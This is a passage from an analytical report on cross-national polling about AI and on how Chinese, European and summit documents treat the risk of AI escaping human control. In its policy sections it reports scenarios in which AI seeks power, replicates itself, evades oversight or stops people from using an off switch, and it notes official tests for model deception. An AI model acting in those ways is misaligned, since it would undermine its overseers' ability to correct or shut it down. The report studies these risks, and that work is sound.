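Extra middle answers might explain a good deal of Japan's low concern. The same calculation raises Japanese concern from 28% to about 39%, or to 45% if all the extra middle answers are counted as concern. So Japan is weaker evidence than South Korea that a rich country can be relaxed about AI.

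Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. This tendency could raise both the excited and the nervous percentages in the Ipsos surveys, but it can't affect Pew's question, which doesn't ask people whether they agree with a statement. If people in Asia agree more readily than Europeans, the Ipsos results overstate how much more excited they are than Europeans and understate how much less nervous they are.

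Translation can change the strength of a word. "Concerned" can describe mild interest or real anxiety, and a French translator has to pick a word such as *préoccupé* or *inquiet*. In the 17-market YouGov survey, the French most often chose "concerned" and Indonesians most often chose "cautious", but some of that difference may come from how the words were translated.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. In Gallup's trial interviews, Lau and Nugroho found that people mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused them, so Gallup now explains AI by naming common uses and specific tools, with examples chosen for each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people who hear about homework helpers may react more warmly than people whose examples include fake videos. Gallup plans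 to check whether its definition produces comparable answers.

Researchers could measure these effects by asking people in each country to rate the same imaginary case, such as a hospital that lets AI choose treatments without a doctor. If Koreans and Americans differ as much about the imaginary hospital as about AI in their own lives, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale or from general attitudes, rather than from conditions in their countries.

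### Income, growth and the "Worried West"

Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, but a country's wealth alone predicts concern poorly. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 36.4% of people were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries, compared with 31.6% in the nine middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer cuts the gap from about 5 points to 2. Income seems to matter more in the 2026 survey, possibly because it covers more poor countries, though non-answers could also affect that result.

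Expected growth could matter more than current income, because people who expect to get richer have more reason to welcome a new technology. That would explain Nigeria and India, where many people have seen phones and the internet improve their lives within a few years. It would also fit Italy and Greece, which are among the most concerned countries and whose economies have stagnated for long periods. The United States doesn't fit, because its economy has grown faster than those of most rich countries, yet its people are as concerned as Italians.

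Gallup's "Paradox of the Worried West" is that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, although frequent users tend to worry less. Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup doesn't know which way the link between use and worry runs. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Gallup's question about trust also covered only whether AI gives accurate information. Someone can trust what a chatbot says about medieval France and still fear what a much more powerful system might do.

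The paradox also depends on who is surveyed. It appears in Gallup's survey, which aims to represent whole populations. But in the consumer survey that Research World describes, heavy use and optimism go together in India, China and other emerging economies, while many developed Western countries are more cautious. If a poor country has a small number of enthusiastic users, its use of AI can look low in Gallup's data but high in a survey of connected consumers.

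Egypt and Palestine, where negative feelings also led, may need a different explanation. Diego-Rosell suggests that severe stress may affect how people answer questions about AI, but says Gallup's data can't separate that stress from their feelings about AI itself. The same could be true in less extreme cases, such as a bad recession.

### Why a pattern between countries can reverse within them

A correlation between countries compares national averages, and those averages depend on much besides the thing being compared. Suppose a share $a$ of people who don't use AI daily are worried, daily users are $b$ points less worried, and a share $u$ of the country uses AI daily. The national figure is then $a - bu$, and the difference between two countries is

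$$(a_1 - a_2) - b(u_1 - u_2)$$

In the earlier invented example, 60% of people in the first country and 30% in the second use AI daily, and in both countries daily users are 20 points less worried than everyone else. Heavier use lowers overall worry in the first country by 6 points relative to the second. But people who don't use AI daily are 20 points more worried in the first country than in the second, so its overall worry is still 14 points higher. It would be wrong to conclude from the national figures that using AI makes people more worried, because in this example it makes them less worried.

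In Pew's 2025 survey, countries where more people had heard a lot about AI were, if anything, more concerned about it. The correlation across the 25 countries is about 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 needed for statistical significance. Within countries, however, the groups that had heard the most (the young, the educated and people who are almost constantly online) were generally less concerned. Awareness of AI also tends to be higher in countries with higher income per person (a correlation of 0.81), so wealth may explain part of the pattern across countries.

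It is therefore more useful to ask why even people who don't use AI much start out more worried in the Worried West than elsewhere. The obvious possible explanations are distrust, fear for jobs and frequent warnings.

### Trust in governments and companies

People who trust their country to regulate AI are generally more enthusiastic about AI. Pew found that 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their country to do so, and people in all three countries were less concerned about AI than the median. Only 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks had this trust, and about half of the people in each country were mainly concerned. Stanford HAI also finds that people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

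These are mostly extreme cases, which make any relationship look stronger than it is. Trust may also result from enthusiasm rather than cause it. In the United States in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats, including leaners, trusted the country to regulate AI. If trust strongly reduced concern, Republicans should have been clearly less concerned than Democrats, but Pew found the two parties about equally concerned that June. Other differences between the parties could have hidden an effect, however.

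Trust in AI brands also varies by region. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives an average net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) of about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. It finds distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rose over the year in nearly every market. High brand trust can coexist with worry about AI. South America has very high trust in AI brands, yet about half of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

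### Fear for jobs

Job fears explain differences within the West better than differences between the West and Asia. About two-thirds of internet users in South Korea and India think AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States, according to S&P Global. Yet South Korea and India had the lowest levels of concern about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. Greater fear of unemployment therefore probably doesn't explain why Americans are more uneasy about AI than Koreans are.

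Career worries and negative views of AI match more closely across nine Western countries. In August 2025, YouGov found that 33–36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were worried about AI's impact on their future careers, compared with 21–28% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Among people aged 18–29, the ranges were 40–49% and 23–38%. The English-speaking countries were also more negative about AI in general. Anxiety about careers may be part of the reason, or people who dislike AI for other reasons may also expect it to harm their careers.

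Only 16–27% of workers across the nine countries were worried about the job they had at the time. Italy also doesn't fit the job explanation well. More Italians thought AI had been good for job security than bad, by 6 points, while more Britons thought it had been bad, by 56 points. But in Pew's survey that year, Italians were 11 points more concerned than Britons about AI in daily life.

People in poorer countries are less pessimistic about jobs partly because more of them have no opinion. TechSpot reports that across the 37 countries in Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 25% weren't sure. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the more common of the two answers. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries are more pessimistic because they expect AI to take mostly office work. That could explain why Nigerians divided almost evenly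 between expecting more jobs and fewer, but Pew didn't ask people why they answered as they did.

### Exposure to warnings

Americans may be more worried because they hear more warnings. Gault notes that AI insiders have repeatedly told them in recent months that the technology could end all life. These recent warnings might have raised the American figures in 2026, but they can't have created the gap between countries, because half of Americans were already mainly concerned in June 2025. Earlier warnings, such as those of 2023, could have contributed to the gap.

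Nobody seems to have compared how often people in different countries hear warnings with how worried they are. The nearest substitute is how much they have heard about AI in general, which is a poor guide to worry. In Pew's 2025 survey, the Japanese had heard the most, with 53% saying "a lot", yet only 28% were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. If exposure matters, it must be because of what people hear. Someone in Japan could, for example, hear a lot about AI from reports on helpful robots without hearing any warnings.

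Attention to AI extends beyond the West. Public First's June 2026 poll covered 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media.

### Rich, Western or English-speaking

Rich, Western and English-speaking countries are overlapping groups, though commentators often treat them as one. The United States belongs to all three, so its example can't show which trait matters for worry about AI catastrophe. Japan and South Korea are rich but not Western, while France and Germany are rich and Western but not English-speaking. India, Nigeria and the Philippines use English widely but are neither rich nor Western.

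Pew's 2025 survey is the best one for separating the labels, because it covers 25 countries and Pew published every national figure. News accounts of the 2026 survey disagree about where excitement exceeds concern. TechSpot names only Israel, while АПН lists five countries. The table gives simple averages of the 2025 national results, counting Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia as Western.

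| Group | Countries | Mainly concerned, all adults | Mainly concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, mainly English-speaking | United States, Australia, Canada, Britain | 46% | 46% |
| Western, other languages | Italy, Greece, Spain, Poland, France, Netherlands, Hungary, Sweden, Germany | 37% | 38% |
| Rich, not Western | Japan, Israel, South Korea | 22% | 23% |
| Latin America | Brazil, Argentina, Mexico | 41% | 43% |
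| English widely used, not Western | South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, India | 26% | 31% |
| Other middle-income countries | Indonesia, Turkey | 29% | 33% |

"Rich" is the least accurate description of the more concerned countries, because outside the West, people in rich countries are less concerned than people in poorer ones. "English-speaking" in the broad sense also fits poorly, since people in India and Nigeria are among the least concerned. That leaves "Western" and "English-speaking" in the narrow sense of the four countries in the top row.

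To compare labels, one can ask how much of the variation between countries each explains. This is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a country's percentage, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all 25, and each group $g$ has $n_g$ countries with an average of $\bar{x}_g$. "Rich" explains 6% of the variation, "English-speaking" 26% and "Western" 32%. Among people who gave an answer, the figures are 1%, 22% and 22%. So "Western" fits general worry best, but only narrowly, and its lead over "English-speaking" disappears if silence doesn't count as a lack of concern.

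Latin America is the biggest problem for the Western label. Its three countries are about as concerned as the West, and counting them as Western would raise the share of variation between countries that the label explains from 32% to 55%. There is a cultural case for counting them, but choosing the definition after seeing the results would make the higher figure less trustworthy. Comparing only two countries can also mislead. Germany (29%) and Japan (28%) are almost identical, which on its own would suggest that being Western makes no difference.

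The English-speaking countries' 9-point lead over the rest of the West may partly reflect how Pew interviewed people. Pew surveyed Australians online and Americans mostly online, but it phoned people in the other 11 Western countries. People may be franker about their worries online than with an interviewer. Canada and Britain, the two English-speaking countries that Pew phoned, average 42%, only 5 points above the nine non-English-speaking countries.

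Some of the English-speaking countries' lead in worry is still probably real, because YouGov found it using the same method in all nine countries it surveyed. In the English-speaking countries, 31–36% thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in the Western European ones. For views of AI products and companies, "rich and English-speaking" may be the best description, as Morning Consult suggests.

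The Philippines doesn't fit any of the labels. Pew didn't include it in 2025, but in the 29-country study of 2024, Filipinos were the most concerned about driverless cars, robot surgery and AI taking jobs. When Pew asked about jobs in 2026, many Filipinos said they weren't sure. People can worry about something without being willing to predict it, so both results may be right.

### Whether the same test works for fear of catastrophe

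For fear of catastrophe, only the language label can be tested, and only partly. YouGov's nine-country poll asked all respondents to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In each country, between 9% and 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war. Because the countries differ by at most 7 points on AI, the English-speaking ones can't average more than 7 points above the others, and the real difference is almost certainly smaller.

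If YouGov interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest of the nine countries, even if opinion were the same in all of them, so some of the differences are probably real. But the poll doesn't show the clear split between English-speaking and other countries that appears in views of AI's benefits and drawbacks. YouGov also ran the poll a year before the warnings of September 2026, which Americans may have heard more about than Danes or Spaniards.

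All nine countries are rich and Western, so the poll can't show whether either of those labels matters.

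## Official statements, scientists' appeals and news coverage outside English-speaking countries

In September 2024, Chinese regulators published a scenario in which future AI competes with humans for control. This was two years before Anthropic researchers' warnings of human extinction made news around the world. Polls about AI catastrophe come mostly from the West, so official documents are some of the best available evidence on whether the idea has spread further. They show what officials believe, or want others to think they believe, which may be quite different from what the public thinks.

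### What Chinese officials have written

Experts drew up the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

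Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, translates the possible result of such a leap as "risks of vying with humanity for control". *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the aim of the principle as avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

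The proposed remedies are for humans to keep the final say over decisions and for developers to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch is a sensible precaution, but it would help least in the framework's scenario, because a power-seeking AI has a reason to stop people from using the switch.

The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists. That could lead to an AI catastrophe too, but in a different way, so counting the phrase in Chinese documents would combine two different fears.

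It is hard to tell how much weight Beijing gives to either. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. China's binding AI rules have mainly controlled politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer judge that the leadership still gives development more weight than risk.

They also give a good reason not to dismiss the framework as diplomacy. Its publishers released it during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although they could have presented it at the United Nations a week later. The first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Both versions came with an official English translation, so foreigners were part of the intended audience, though probably not the main one.

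Government bodies have since done some practical work on the risk. In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to the tests it runs on AI models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In May, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests that the regulators were thinking about malfunctioning products at least as much as about AI taking over from humans.

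Other evidence suggests that the risk is a low priority in China. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Chinese regulation of the most advanced models doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on what the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, calls "timely reporting to the government".

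In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". Most of the speech was about growth, openness and help for developing countries, and he didn't mention extinction.

Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She doubts it shows fear of AI with goals of its own. Chinese policy has long called for "controllable" technology, which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control as preserving human judgment and power.

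That definition may be closer to the Western debate than Arcesati suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* counts gradual dependence on AI as a passive form of loss of control. A party official and a Western researcher could both fear that people will stop thinking for themselves, even if neither expects a machine uprising.

Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the forum, thinks the tone changed because Chinese AI has progressed. While Chinese models lagged, their safety seemed a distant problem. Now that they are near the frontier, Chinese leaders have more reason both to take the danger seriously and to look responsible to foreign customers and governments, and either motive would lead them to say the same things.

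Beijing accepts the risk but hasn't supported a slowdown. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief called for one, the state newspaper Global Times called the idea a "Cold War" tactic. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six main risks of AI, including the threat to the security of the political regime. The ruling party's worries about losing control of AI and losing control of the country may therefore be connected.

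### Europe, Japan and the developing world

The European Union has gone further than China in turning the idea into duties for companies. Its AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the models' "systemic risk", as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes. The act's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four such risks that developers should assess. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act.

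In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The speech shows that the worry had reached the top of European politics, though she was quoting a statement by an American research group, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

Japan led the Hiroshima Process, through which the Group of Seven rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code asks developers to consider several dangers, including models that copy themselves or train other models. The group's seven members include the United States, Britain and Canada, so the code doesn't show that Japanese officials would have raised these dangers on their own.

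Many documents from poorer countries give priority to development and people's rights. The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI is subtitled *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 is mainly about protecting people from harmful uses of AI, such as discrimination. A government could have these priorities and still think AI might cause human extinction, because a government with few AI companies can do much more about how local hospitals use AI than about what a laboratory in California builds.

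*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing the risk of loss of control. Singapore is a clear case of official interest outside the West, but it is part of the English-speaking world, since English is one of its official languages and the main one in government.

### The summit declarations from 2023 to 2026

Governments from every region signed the declaration from the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It refers to AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to China Daily, 28 countries signed, including China and the United States. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were also signatories, as was the European Union.

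Later summits attracted more governments but paid less attention to catastrophe.

| Summit | Who signed | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU | Named, as "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministerial statement) | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Named, as "severe risks", including AI that can "evade human oversight" |
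| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China, India and Japan, but not the United States or Britain | Dropped |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first, including the United States and China | Not one of the seven themes |

The New Delhi Declaration is nonbinding, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organizations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists Brazil, Japan, Russia and the European Union among the endorsers.

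According to Bhavsar's summary in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the declaration's themes include wider access to AI, economic growth, science and "secure and trusted systems". The last theme could cover the risk of an AI resisting control, but it could equally cover the security of a bank's chatbot. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from an AI education company, approves of what it calls a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading benefits.

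The choice of hosts probably explains much of this change. Britain organized the first summit around the dangers of advanced AI and co-hosted the second. France, with India as co-chair, then shifted the focus to investment and public benefits, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the technology. The growing number of signatories also matters, because 86 governments can agree more easily on economic growth than on the chance of extinction.

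A week after Xi's speech, China hosted a forum of Pacific economies in Chengdu. The joint statement, reproduced in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), refers to AI that prioritizes security and to innovation that addresses risks. It doesn't mention loss of control, even though China has that concern and helped to write the statement. The absence of catastrophe from a joint declaration is therefore poor evidence that the signatories don't worry about it.

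A signature is also weak evidence that a government is worried about AI catastrophe. Governments can sign a nonbinding text to please the host, appear in the group photograph or avoid being left out of later talks. Kenya's signature at Bletchley shows that Kenyan officials didn't object to the word "catastrophic" strongly enough to refuse to sign, but it doesn't show that they had thought much about it.

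### Scientists' joint appeals

Chinese scientists have signed much stronger statements about AI risk than their government has made. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), they meet Western colleagues to discuss extreme risks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), and Shanghai (July 2025). The Beijing group recommended red lines that AI developers should never cross, and the Shanghai group discussed misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

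According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the statements from the first three meetings, and Geoffrey Hinton of Canada signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has also taken part, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The organizers set out to connect China and the West, so the meetings give little idea of what scientists in India, Brazil or Africa think.

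Other Chinese scientists have publicly given similar warnings. In July 2023, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button". Both quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the race toward superintelligence. The statements are real, but MIRI chose ones that make cooperation with China look possible, so they can't show how typical such views are among Chinese scientists or officials.

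In the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, over 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the United Nations to set binding limits on AI, according to Lu's contribution to DigiChina. The signatories include Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Counting all the signatories by country would be useful, but the totals wouldn't reliably show how worried each country's scientists are, because they would partly reflect whom the organizers knew and which languages they wrote in.

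### How one warning traveled through the news

A Reuters report from September 14, 2026, shows how a story about losing control of AI can spread between languages. The report noted warnings from Anthropic's researchers, then described China's rules of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Straits Times published it in Singapore late that afternoon. Three hours later, Bangkokbiznews' *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026) described the same rules in Thai and also linked the renewed concern to Anthropic.

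CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) appeared the next day under the same headline. Its summary emphasizes that Chinese policymakers mostly consider AI powerful "but governable". Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, reported in Portuguese in *Mídia* (2026) that China had stepped up its warnings after American researchers brought up existential risks.

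Readers in at least three languages therefore encountered the idea within a day. But the articles probably all go back to one Reuters report, so they aren't four independent signs of concern. The Portuguese version also makes the Chinese position look more like a reaction to Americans than it was. Chinese regulators had published their scenario two years earlier.

Individual articles can't show how often news coverage of AI mentions extinction or loss of human control. To measure that, researchers would need to do a content analysis, drawing random samples of articles about AI in several languages and having fluent readers record whether each one mentions either risk. Keyword searches would take less work but would be unreliable, because a term like 失控, Chinese for "loss of control", can also describe a skidding car.

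The samples would have to be fairly large. Suppose extinction appears in 5% of English articles about AI and 3% of Thai ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.05-0.03)^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

articles in each language. They would also have to decide what to do with copies. If the question is what Thai readers see, a translated Reuters story counts as much as any other. If the question is whether Thai journalists consider the danger important, an article by a Thai reporter who went out and interviewed Thai scientists is much better evidence.

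### Is the debate an English-speaking export?

There is a good case that talk of AI catastrophe is an export from English-speaking countries. Von der Leyen took her words about extinction from an American statement, which Yi Zeng also signed. Catastrophe featured most prominently in the declarations of the two summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted, and later declarations left it out. In spring 2026, three American policy researchers traveled to China to discuss loss of control, where, according to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they "made the American case".

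Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in catastrophic AI risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, years before ChatGPT. Their influence grew when they joined international forums such as the Bletchley summit, so the concern had both Chinese and foreign roots. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a metaphor for the danger and argues for designing systems around the worst case (Weng, 2025).

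Chinese leaders kept raising AI risk after American officials lost interest in it, which is better evidence that they weren't merely copying Washington. In autumn 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI, according to AI Safety in China. A year later, Trump was calling AI risk a hoax. Between those two statements, Xi made his first known public reference to losing control of AI. American scientists and companies, whose warnings grew louder over the same period, may still have influenced him.

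An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether people elsewhere believe it. Officials can adopt foreign vocabulary for a summit while their public thinks about prices and jobs. People can worry without prompting from officials, as in Brazil, where about half the public is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, although the government has said little about catastrophe.

Searching in English makes the debate look more confined to English-speaking countries than it is. China's framework is easy to find because its publishers translated it, but Weng's paper and the Thai article are harder to find. A government memo in Portuguese or a television debate in Hindi would be harder still, so the lack of well-known examples from Brazil or India is only weak evidence that people there aren't discussing the danger.
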